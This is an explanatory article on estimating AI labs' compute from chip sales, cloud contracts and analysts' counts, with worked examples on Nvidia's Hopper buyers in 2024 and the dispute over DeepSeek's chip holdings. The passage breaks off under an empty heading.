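# Estimating a rival AI lab's compute from chip purchases and cloud contracts

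## What counts as a lab's compute and who keeps records of it

An AI lab's compute is the computing power it uses to train models, run experiments and answer users' requests (inference). Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The labs that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which now belongs to SpaceX.

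Labs publish little about their hardware. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, found no sign of the chips behind at least 40% of the top models. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, only OpenAI has published its total capacity over several years, and it gave those figures in electrical power rather than chips. So outsiders work from other people's records. Epoch AI builds its estimates from company disclosures, press reports and analysts' figures, all of which trace back to someone who sold, bought or housed the chips.

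### One chip, five sets of books

The Nvidia GPUs that run a lab's models are made in Taiwan by TSMC, a foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC publishes its revenue every month, and for August 2026 TSMC (2026) announced NT$514.81 billion, up 53.3% on a year earlier, without naming the customers who paid it. Its yearly accounts give slightly more detail. In a Taiwan News story reposted on a forum by user nl (2026), TSMC's biggest buyer of 2025 appears only as "client A". Reporters worked out that this was Nvidia because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said that his company was now TSMC's top customer. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* gives the amount as NT$726.9 billion, with Nvidia's share of TSMC's revenue rising from 12% to 19% in a year. These figures are a good check on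 Nvidia's growth, but they don't show where the chips went.

The chip designer keeps the most useful public record. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, the third quarter of its fiscal 2027. To estimate the number of chips sold, Epoch AI subtracts networking revenue, splits the rest among chip models using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, and divides by an average price per chip. Prices are the weak point because Nvidia does not publish them and analysts disagree about them.

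Nvidia also tells investors how much it depends on its largest buyers. In its report for the quarter to April 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that three unnamed "direct customers" accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of revenue. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) reported that the largest in the next quarter, also unnamed, accounted for 16%. A direct customer is whoever pays Nvidia, which may be a contractor assembling servers for several cloud companies at once, so these percentages can't be assumed to represent individual companies such as Microsoft or Meta. In *Segment Information*, a note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came ultimately from end customers in the United States and Europe.

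The buyers of interest are mostly "indirect customers", who get the hardware through another company, as *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* pointed out for Nvidia's earlier accounts. Nvidia itself has to estimate their purchases, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. Labs that rent are one step further removed. Nvidia comes closest to naming one when it says that an "AI research and deployment company" contributed a "meaningful amount" of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so the identification is fairly safe, but the amount is unknown.

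Nvidia reports "hyperscale" sales separately from all others, but it can change which sales belong in each category. The hyperscalers are Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, the largest US data center owners. Nvidia originally reported hyperscale revenue of $37.9 billion for the April 2026 quarter. Three months later, after it reclassified some of those sales, its *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides* gave $43.1 billion for the same quarter. Dividing the first figure among the five companies would have produced estimates totaling about 12% less than the second.

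Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, and Google buys them from Broadcom. The sale is therefore included in Broadcom's AI revenue, and Epoch AI has to estimate Google's share of it. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI relies mainly on a volume figure that Amazon chose to disclose.

Server makers such as Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn), Dell and Supermicro then put the accelerators into servers. Hon Hai reports its sales monthly. They were NT$832.1 billion in April 2026, according to Focus Taiwan (2026), and NT$2.51 trillion, or $79 billion, from April to June, according to Fortune (2026). These figures are among the earliest signals available, but also among the hardest to interpret because they include iPhone assembly.

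The cloud company that buys the servers records them as capital expenditure, or capex. Every hyperscaler publishes its capex, but Epoch AI notes that none reports AI chip spending separately. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and Google's combines Nvidia GPUs with TPUs. Microsoft and Meta rely mainly on Nvidia, so their totals are a better check on outside estimates of their chip purchases.

Cloud customers also disclose purchase commitments, which are money they are contractually bound to pay later, and cloud companies disclose their backlog, the value of signed contracts they have yet to fulfill. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses both. Meta reported about $30 billion of non-cancelable commitments due in 2026. That total includes other things, so it is only an upper limit on what Meta could be spending under its cloud contracts. CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds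 (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips), has disclosed contracts with OpenAI worth $22 billion. Such totals cover several years, and most of the chips may not be running yet.

Estimates that draw on CoreWeave's accounts can also count the same GPU more than once. CoreWeave's top two customers supplied 45% and 20% of its revenue in early 2026, and Epoch AI takes them to be Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft rents some neocloud capacity to rent out to others, so one GPU can appear in CoreWeave's capex, Microsoft's cloud business and a lab's fleet. An estimator who adds up the three will count it three times.

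The lab is at the end of the chain. A private company doesn't have to publish accounts, so for years outsiders had only leaked cloud bills, investor memos and occasional boasts from executives. That changes when a company sells shares to the public and has to file a prospectus, called an S-1. SpaceX's S-1, filed in May 2026, stated the combined power of its two large AI sites near Memphis.

Epoch AI also uses satellite images and building permits, which don't depend on the accounts, to estimate how much computing equipment a site can power. Analysts can infer a fair amount about a site's capacity from a photograph of its cooling units, but they can't tell who the tenant is.

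### The gap between sold and running

Chip vendors book revenue when hardware reaches their immediate customer, who may be a server assembler. Somebody then has to build the server, ship it, install it and connect the power. The time between the sale and a working chip is the deployment lag. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters but says detailed evidence is lacking. CoreWeave once said installation alone took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months in early 2025.

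The lag between buying chips and running them matters more the faster a company's purchases grow. If its cumulative purchases triple every year, 76% of the chips it has bought are running with a lag of one quarter, and 58% with a lag of two quarters. An uneven lag causes a subtler error. Epoch AI illustrates this with an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest go into service immediately. At the same growth rate, 56% of the chips would be running, but an estimator who applied the typical one-year delay to all of them would conclude that only a third were.

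### Chips, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Chip counts are a poor way to compare labs' compute, because a new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one. Estimators therefore convert them to H100-equivalents, or H100e. They divide the number of 8-bit operations per second that the manufacturer claims for a chip by the figure for one Nvidia H100, which is 1,979 trillion. 8-bit numbers are a coarse format that suits much AI work. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e.

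This rating measures a chip's theoretical performance. It ignores memory, for example, so Epoch AI scores Nvidia's H100 and H200 both at exactly 1, even though the H100 has 80 gigabytes and the H200 has 141. It also leaves out how well a lab's engineers keep the chips busy.

The other common unit is electrical power, usually in gigawatts. Data center owners use it to plan and describe their sites, and satellite images help to estimate it. "A gigawatt" can refer to at least two things. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment, while facility power also includes cooling and other building loads. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), and Epoch AI allows for values from 1.1 to 1.7. With that range, a company that announces one gigawatt of facility power has between 590 and 910 megawatts of IT power. The rated power of the chips alone is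 lower still, at roughly half of what the whole site draws.

One fleet can have more chips than another and need more power, yet have less compute. This would be true of a hypothetical fleet of 150,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips compared with one of 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, counting each GPU separately. By Epoch AI's figures, a Trainium2 is worth 0.66 H100e and needs about 871 watts of IT power, while a GB200 is worth 2.53 H100e and needs about 2,090 watts.

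| | Trainium2 fleet | GB200 fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| IT power | 131 MW | 105 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 98,000 | 126,500 |

The Amazon fleet has three times as many chips as the Nvidia fleet and draws a quarter more power, but the Nvidia fleet has nearly 30% more computing capacity. Ranking two labs by gigawatts shows only which has the bigger electricity connection. Comparing their computing capacity also requires knowing which chips each lab uses.

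### Owned compute and used compute

Most of the records above cover the owners of the hardware, who are often not the labs using it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents the rest from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs each get a share of their parent company's chips. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, owns most of the hardware that lab uses but has begun renting some of its chips to others.

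Owned compute belongs to a company, and used compute is whatever a lab can run its work on, whoever owns it. A TPU that Anthropic rents from Google counts as owned by Google and used by Anthropic, and DeepMind can't use it. "Used" includes any chip available to the lab, and Epoch AI does not try to model how many rented chips sit idle.

A lab that rents compute receives bills, which can leak. Compute is harder to estimate for DeepMind and Meta's lab, which are part of larger companies. When Google assigns TPUs to DeepMind rather than to its advertising systems, no sale takes place, so no commercial record covers the decision. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips Google had could still be badly wrong about DeepMind's share.

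Some compute doesn't clearly fit either label. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers, and the lab may earn money from that compute without being able to switch it to research. Epoch AI counts this capacity for Anthropic because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. It excludes Microsoft's capacity from OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for it. Whether this compute is counted could shift the estimates for these two labs by around 10 to 25%.

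### How an estimate gets its interval

Because so many inputs are uncertain, a single number would mislead, so most estimates in later sections give a central figure with a 90% interval. These intervals usually come from a Monte Carlo model. For example, press reports might suggest that a lab that rents all its compute spends about $4 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $3.2 billion to $5 billion. The price is probably about $2 per H100e-hour, with a range of $1.60 to $2.50. Dividing $4 billion by $2 and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 228,000 H100e. The model repeats this division many thousands of times, each time drawing a random spending figure and a random price from distributions that favor the middle of those ranges. The median of the results is the central figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the interval, here about 167,000 and 313,000. Pairing the lowest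 spending with the highest price, and the highest spending with the lowest price, would have given a wider range of 146,000 to 357,000. The simulated interval is narrower because independent errors seldom all push the estimate in the same direction.

Errors in the inputs sometimes move together, and a simulation that treats them as independent then makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If two inputs come from the same leaked document, for example, one mistake affects both. The simulation also can't improve on the ranges entered into it, and Epoch AI says that some of its own involve guesswork. Shared errors complicate comparisons between companies too. Two owners' intervals may overlap mainly because Nvidia's total chip sales are uncertain, and Epoch AI warns that the overlap is then little help in judging which owner has more.

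### Who needs the number, and how exactly

An investor in a chip maker or a cloud company mostly wants to know whether demand is still growing and how much of it hangs on one or two labs. When a fleet triples in a year, an error of a quarter in its size does not change that picture much. (Epoch AI does not offer its ownership data for financial analysis, though investors can of course read it.)

A competitor needs a tighter estimate because it has to commit to chips and power well before it can use them, and it will plan differently against a rival of its own size than against one with double the compute. OpenAI estimated Anthropic's data center capacity in a memo for its investors. A range is useful for this purpose if its upper bound is less than twice its lower bound, and the year-on-year trend may be even more useful.

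Estimating a rival's compute is hardest for a party checking a safety agreement that limits what labs build, because it needs to find compute the rival didn't declare, and a reasonably accurate estimate of the total can easily miss that. If a lab declares a million H100e and an outside estimate gives the same figure, plus or minus 30%, the lab could have another 300,000 H100e and still be within the estimate's range. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known training runs of its time, on 16,000 H100s, so the undeclared compute could equal eighteen such clusters.

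## Dividing Nvidia's sales among its buyers, 2023 to 2024

Outsiders who estimated AI companies' compute in 2023 and 2024 mostly started from Nvidia's revenue. They converted it into a number of chips, then divided the chips among buyers in proportion to what each spent. This method estimates the compute each buyer owns, so it covers Microsoft and Amazon but not OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From revenue to chips

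The calculation is easiest to follow for 2024 because Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025, nearly matches the calendar year. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $115.2 billion for that period, of which about $102 billion came from what it calls compute and the rest from networking. Compute revenue includes a little software and cloud income, and Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of it comes from hardware. The midpoint, 97%, gives about $99 billion in hardware revenue.

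That money came from several kinds of chip. Nvidia's main products in 2024 were the H100 and H200, both from its Hopper generation. It also sold the H20, a much weaker Hopper chip for the Chinese market, which brought in $12.9 billion, or about 13% of the total. In the last quarter Nvidia began delivering Blackwell, the next generation, and its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results* gives Blackwell revenue of $11.0 billion for those three months. Subtracting the H20 and Blackwell revenue leaves about $75 billion for the H100 and H200.

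Epoch AI puts the 2024 price of these two chips at $25,000 to $32,000, with a central value of $28,200. Dividing $75 billion by $28,200 gives 2.67 million chips, close to Epoch AI's own figure of about 2.7 million Hopper chips sold in 2024. The same calculation for the H20, at about $12,200 each, gives 1.06 million. Analysts quoted by Reuters put H20 shipments that year at about 1 million.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the price. At $32,000 per chip, the $75 billion would have bought 2.35 million chips, and at $25,000 it would have bought 3 million. Published prices are hard to compare because some are for a GPU alone and others are for its share of a complete server. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server sold for 38% more than its GPUs alone. Nvidia sold both, so its average revenue per chip was between the two. In September 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the H100 at $20,000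 to $23,000 after a price cut, but the H200 was probably more expensive. Its extra memory cost Nvidia roughly $1,000, which would add about $4,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual profit margin.

In October 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's model has 4.3 million over the same period, only 7% more. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because the model was not independent of Huang's figure. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. The corrected model produced more Hoppers than Huang had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and ended up with almost the same total as before. Epoch AI's breakdown also implies that Hopper chips earned about $126 billion rather than $100 billion. Rounding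 may account for part of this difference, but the rest is unexplained.

An earlier check, from 2023, was even weaker. The research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia had sold 500,000 H100s in one quarter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* multiplied this by prices of $20,000 to $40,000 to get $10 billion to $20 billion, and concluded that the estimate agreed with Nvidia's reported data center revenue of $14.5 billion. But with such a wide price range, any count between about 360,000 and 725,000 would have agreed with that revenue.

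Anyone repeating the calculation also has to check which chips a published count includes. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023*, the research firm TechInsights counted 3.76 million Nvidia data center GPUs shipped in 2023. Nvidia's compute revenue for roughly the same period was $38.9 billion, or about $10,300 per GPU, a third of the price of an H100. Most of those GPUs must have been cheaper models, so treating them all as H100s would inflate the compute estimate several times over.

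### Who bought the chips

In its public statements, Nvidia breaks down its sales by groups of buyers. It attributed about 45% of data center revenue to cloud service providers in the quarter to July 2024, and about 50% to "large" cloud service providers in the quarter to January 2025. Meta is one of Nvidia's biggest customers but doesn't run a public cloud, so both figures probably exclude it. CIO Dive reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, named Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as large cloud providers that had installed Blackwell. Epoch AI assumes that the percentages refer to the same four companies.

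In Nvidia's filing for the July 2024 quarter, four unnamed direct customers, mostly server makers and distributors, accounted for 14%, 11%, 11% and 10% of its revenue. Their combined share of about 46% is close to the cloud providers' 45% only by coincidence. The figures caused some confusion, with Quartz suggesting that Nvidia's top buyers were likely to include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla.

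Estimators relied on financial analysts for individual companies' shares. Business Insider reported that Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS believed Microsoft was the customer behind 19% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2024. Bloomberg's analysts, in estimates through January 2025, also attributed 19% to Microsoft, with 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

These shares were not very stable. An earlier Bloomberg set, quoted by Business Insider, had Microsoft at 15% and Meta at 13%, so Microsoft's share went from about 15% larger than Meta's to more than double it. The figures cover different periods, and some of the change may be real. Still, using the older share instead of the newer one would add over 110,000 Hoppers to an estimate of Meta's 2024 purchases.

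Omdia counted chips instead of dollars. It estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000, figures reported that December by Fortune (2024) among others. It also estimated that Oracle bought 125,000. According to Mora's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia*, Omdia based its estimates on companies' capital expenditures, server shipments, and information from vendors and sales channels.

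Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs* also gives Omdia's figures for other large buyers, with about 230,000 GPUs each for the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent and about 200,000 for xAI and Tesla together. The Chinese purchases were presumably mostly H20s, since US export rules barred sales of the H100 to China. The 2.7 million above leaves out the H20, so it can be compared with Omdia's counts for American companies but not with its count of all Hoppers.

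### Total revenue, data center revenue and discounts

Bloomberg's percentages are shares of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming cards, so they need to be converted to shares of data center revenue before being applied to the chip total. Data center sales were $115.2 billion out of $130.5 billion in fiscal 2025, or 88%. If Microsoft bought no gaming cards, its 19% of total revenue was 19 ÷ 0.88, or about 21.6%, of data center revenue. On the same assumption, Meta's 9.3% becomes 10.6%, Amazon's 7.5% becomes 8.5% and Alphabet's 5.6% becomes 6.4%.

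Epoch AI combined Bloomberg's shares with Omdia's counts before making this conversion. It first turned Omdia's chip counts into shares of revenue by assuming that the five American companies together made up 45% of Nvidia's total. Microsoft had 485,000 of the five companies' 1.2 million chips, or about 40%, and 40% of 45% is 18%, close to Bloomberg's 19%. The agreement supports the split among the companies, but it can't show whether Omdia's counts were too high or too low overall, because the 45% was an assumption. After rounding, Epoch AI settled on 21% of data center revenue for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google. It estimated roughly 5% for Oracle using only Omdia's data.

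In these shares, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle add up to 42%, but Nvidia's own figures for large cloud providers were 45 to 50%. Some of the missing share could belong to Oracle, which analysts covered least. The 50% figure may also be too high for the full year, because it comes from a quarter in which the large clouds led purchases of the new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI raised several of the shares for 2025 but kept the analysts' figures for 2024.

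There is one more correction, for bulk discounts. Big buyers pay less per chip, so a dollar of their spending represents more chips than a dollar of anyone else's. Let *h* be the hyperscalers' share of the market, *d* their discount and *P* the price that everyone else pays. A hyperscaler then pays P(1 − d), and the average price across all buyers is

hP(1 − d) + (1 − h)P = P(1 − hd).

Dividing this average by the hyperscaler's price gives the number of chips it gets per dollar, relative to the average buyer:

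(1 − hd) / (1 − d).

Suppose hyperscalers make up half the market and get 10% off a price of $30,000. They pay $27,000, the average is $28,500, and the ratio is about 1.06. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less than neoclouds for servers, and with a 5% discount the ratio falls to 1.03. (Strictly, *h* should be a share of chips, whereas Nvidia discloses shares of revenue. Correcting for that changes 1.056 to 1.053, which is too small to matter here.)

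Multiplying 2.7 million Hoppers by each company's share, and by 1.045 as a middle value for the discount, gives these estimates for 2024.

| Buyer | Share of data center revenue | Hoppers implied by revenue | Omdia's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 590,000 | 485,000 |
| Meta | 11% | 310,000 | 224,000 |
| Amazon | 8% | 225,000 | 196,000 |
| Google | 8% | 225,000 | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 5% | 140,000 | 125,000 |

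The revenue method gives about a quarter more chips in total than Omdia does. Both put Microsoft far ahead and Meta second, as expected, since Omdia's counts helped set the revenue method's shares.

### What estimators published in late 2024

The first estimates to use this method were cruder. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), an analysis for Epoch AI, covered the ten quarters from the beginning of 2022 to July 2024. Nvidia's data center revenue over that time was $111 billion, of which You and Owen attributed around $90 billion to AI chips. They treated all AI chips sold in 2022 as A100s, the H100's predecessor, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, and all those sold afterwards as H100s at $20,000 to $40,000 each. They calculated a total of roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, using 16-bit rather than 8-bit speeds.

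About $80 billion of the chip revenue came after 2022, enough for 2 million H100s at the top of the price range or 4 million at the bottom. Buyers' shares were also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the largest buyer, Microsoft, ran from 12% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, so even with the total fixed at 3 million H100s, Microsoft could have had anywhere from 360,000 to 750,000. Google's own TPUs were worth at least 600,000 H100s, and as The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reported, Epoch AI concluded that Google probably had more AI compute than any other company. That conclusion didn't depend on dividing Nvidia's sales very precisely.

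In a forum post from November 2024, one writer estimated that Microsoft would have 750,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year, by scaling Meta's public target of 600,000 by estimated revenue shares. The writer found Epoch AI's analysis only after writing the post and noted that the two mostly agreed but probably relied on much of the same evidence, so their agreement only weakly confirms either. The range was defined more loosely than a 90% interval, as the values that the writer thought a plausible best guess might take.

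Epoch AI has since replaced its 2024 estimates with a larger dataset, which it announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The newer model separates chips by type and quarter, uses different prices for different years, and adds an estimate of Oracle's purchases. It also removes the chips Nvidia made for China before dividing the rest among American companies, whereas the 2024 version counted the China chips as H100s. The 2024 numbers are best treated as a record of what outsiders could work out at the time.

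### Meta's 350,000 H100s

Meta was the only one of these buyers to announce a specific number of Nvidia chips in advance. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta's infrastructure would include "350,000 H100s by the end of this year", in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*. Many readers took this as the number Meta planned to buy in 2024, including SiliconANGLE in the headline of *Meta plans to buy 350K Nvidia GPUs to build artificial general intelligence* (2024). Epoch AI describes a plan to buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024, about 12.5% of all those sold. If that were right, Meta had planned to buy about one and a half times the 224,000 that Omdia counted.

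However, Zuckerberg was describing the H100s Meta would have at the end of 2024, including those it already owned. Reuters' *Meta bringing together AI research and product teams* (2024) used the verb "have", and two months later Meta (2024) wrote that its build-out would "include" 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Omdia had estimated that Meta bought 150,000 H100s in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Subtracting those from the 350,000 leaves 200,000 for 2024, slightly fewer than Omdia's count for that year, which resolves most of the apparent contradiction.

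This doesn't show that Omdia was right. The 150,000 is also an Omdia estimate, so if Omdia tends to undercount Meta's purchases, the subtraction contains the same error. Meta never confirmed whether it had reached its target. The target also covered only H100s, while Omdia's count for 2024 included other Hopper chips such as the H200.

Meta's broader target doesn't help much either. Zuckerberg expected Meta to have almost 600,000 H100-equivalents including "other GPUs", but didn't specify which ones. Some were AMD's MI300 chips and some may have been older Nvidia hardware. If Meta bought 200,000 H100s and 100,000 H200s in 2024, it would have met the H100 target and ended the year close to the revenue method's estimate of 310,000. If it bought the same number of H100s but only 24,000 H200s, its total would match Omdia's count exactly. Nothing Meta has published rules out either total.

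### Nvidia's count for four cloud companies

Nvidia (2025) provided a better test of Omdia's counts at its developer conference in March 2025, where it showed a slide with 1.3 million Hopper GPUs for the "Top 4 US CSPs" (cloud service providers) in 2024. Omdia's counts for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle total 975,000, which is 25% lower.

The two figures cover the same companies. In the conference transcript published as *NVIDIA at GTC 2025* (2025), Huang named the four as Amazon, Microsoft's Azure, Google's GCP and Oracle's OCI, and said that AI companies, start-ups and enterprises were not included. The next day Huang told analysts that the slide's figure for Blackwell orders also left out Meta, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (2025). That remark was about Blackwell, but the slide used one heading for both generations.

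The chips match as well. The slide's 3.6 million Blackwells were 1.8 million by the usual count, because Nvidia had started counting the two pieces of silicon in each package as separate GPUs. The 1.3 million Hoppers need no such adjustment, because each has only one piece. The China-only H20 shouldn't cause a problem either, since American cloud companies had no reason to buy it. Huang described the Hopper number as shipments, whereas the Blackwell number consisted of orders, many still unfilled.

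Omdia's figures appeared in mid-December 2024, and Epoch AI suggests that they may cover only part of the year. This is plausible because Omdia's 975,000 GPUs are 75% of Nvidia's 1.3 million, and 76% of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 data center revenue without Blackwell, which was about $104 billion, came in the first three quarters. But the press presented Omdia's numbers as purchases for the whole year, and a firm that tracks server shipments could miss chips for other reasons. For example, some of the GPUs that Nvidia shipped in late 2024 would still have been with server makers when the year ended.

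The revenue method was more accurate. Its estimates for the same four companies total 1.18 million, 9% below Nvidia's figure. Those estimates used the analysts' shares, which add up to 42%. Using Nvidia's own 45 to 50% instead, along with the discount correction, gives 1.25 million to 1.43 million, a range that includes Nvidia's figure.

That calculation leaves out two factors that have opposite effects. The four companies bought no H20s, so their share of the remaining Hoppers was higher than their share of data center revenue. They were also the leading early buyers of Blackwell, which left less of their spending for Hopper. If they accounted for 47.5% of data center revenue and for between half and all of the $11 billion spent on Blackwell, the estimate is about 1.3 million to 1.6 million Hoppers. Nvidia's figure is at the bottom of that range, so the method may slightly overestimate purchases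 after both adjustments.

For 2024, the revenue method was probably within about 20% for the four cloud companies combined. Its estimates for each company can't be checked the same way, because Nvidia has not published a breakdown of the 1.3 million, and moving 150,000 chips from Microsoft to Amazon would not change the estimated total. Microsoft bought about 650,000 Hoppers in 2024 if Omdia undercounted all four companies by the same proportion, but the number could be close to Omdia's original estimate of 485,000 if the missing chips were mostly Oracle's or Google's.

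## The dispute over DeepSeek's chips, from January 2025

Dividing Nvidia's revenue among its customers is little use for estimating how many chips a small buyer has. A lab that bought 10,000 of the 2.7 million Hoppers sold in 2024 would account for less than 0.4% of them, far below the method's margin of error. DeepSeek, a private Chinese lab in Hangzhou, is especially hard to estimate because it files no public accounts and mostly runs its own data centers, so there are few cloud bills to leak.

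DeepSeek released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on January 20, 2025. Both seemed remarkably good for their reported cost. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, and outsiders began arguing about how many chips DeepSeek really had.

### The 2,048 chips that trained V3

In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek stated that it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same processing speed but slower connections between chips. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, accounted for 2.664 million.

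DeepSeek multiplied the total GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get the widely quoted cost of $5.576 million. It also wrote that this figure left out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

The GPU-hours are easy to check roughly. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token, or piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

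6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That total, divided by 2.664 million GPU-hours, is about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 17% of the H800's rated 8-bit speed. Reaching this speed doesn't require exceptional efficiency. Epoch AI checked the reported hours independently in *What went into training DeepSeek r1* and found them "if anything high". *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts a similar figure of 2.5 million GPU-hours from general formulas.

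All these checks rely on the number of training tokens that DeepSeek reported. Anyone can count the parameters in the published model, but the model doesn't reveal how much text it was trained on. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text as it reported, it would have needed about twice the compute.

Nvidia's internal records also give 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for V3, according to a January 2026 letter from the chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), but this may not be independent confirmation. The sentence quoted in the letter matches one in the abstract of DeepSeek's paper word for word, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it.

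### The 50,000 Hoppers

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total holdings came from SemiAnalysis on January 31, 2025. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs. They warned that this did not mean 50,000 H100s, as some people were already claiming. DeepSeek shared the GPUs in their estimate with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading and serving users as well as training and research.

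Patel and colleagues included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s in the total of 50,000, along with "orders for many more H20's". In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave SemiAnalysis's full breakdown, which also lists 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. The A100s are older than Hopper, so they are not part of the 50,000. The table converts these counts to H100e.

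| Chip | SemiAnalysis's count | H100e | Legal to sell to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Yes, as of January 2025 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Until October 2022 |

The 50,000 Hoppers were therefore equivalent to only about 24,500 H100s. It is also unclear how many of the H20s had arrived, since Patel and colleagues reported orders, not deliveries.

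According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, so nobody outside the firm can repeat the estimate. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. At the prices used earlier for 2024, with A100s at $12,500 each and 38% added for the rest of the server, the 60,000 chips in the table would cost about $1.5 billion. SemiAnalysis probably calculated the spending from the chip counts, so the spending figure does little to confirm them.

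Patel and colleagues called themselves "confident" only about a much weaker claim, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. On the same assumptions, the A100s and H800s alone would have cost about $560 million, so DeepSeek could have done most of that spending without buying any banned chips.

### Why both figures could be right

DeepSeek reported the chips it used for one training run that lasted about eight weeks. SemiAnalysis estimated all the chips available to two companies, possibly including chips still on order. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, training V3 used about a fifth of them, and the rest were available for experiments, other models or answering users.

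Labs normally train a model on a small fraction of their chips. Meta's 16,000-chip run for Llama 3 405B used less than 5% of the 350,000 H100s it planned to have by the end of 2024. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips were about 4% of 50,000. Patel and colleagues explain that labs spread their chips over many tasks and that putting them all in one place is difficult.

The run shows that DeepSeek must have had at least 2,048 suitable chips, but it sets no maximum. That one cluster could have repeated all of V3's training six times in a year, and 20,000 such chips could have done it more than 60 times. The cost figure has the same limitation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom CSIS quotes, called the final run a "very unhelpful" basis for estimating what a project really cost. Allen agreed but didn't accuse DeepSeek of deception on this point, since its paper was clear about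 what the $5.6 million covered.

### High-Flyer's earlier purchases

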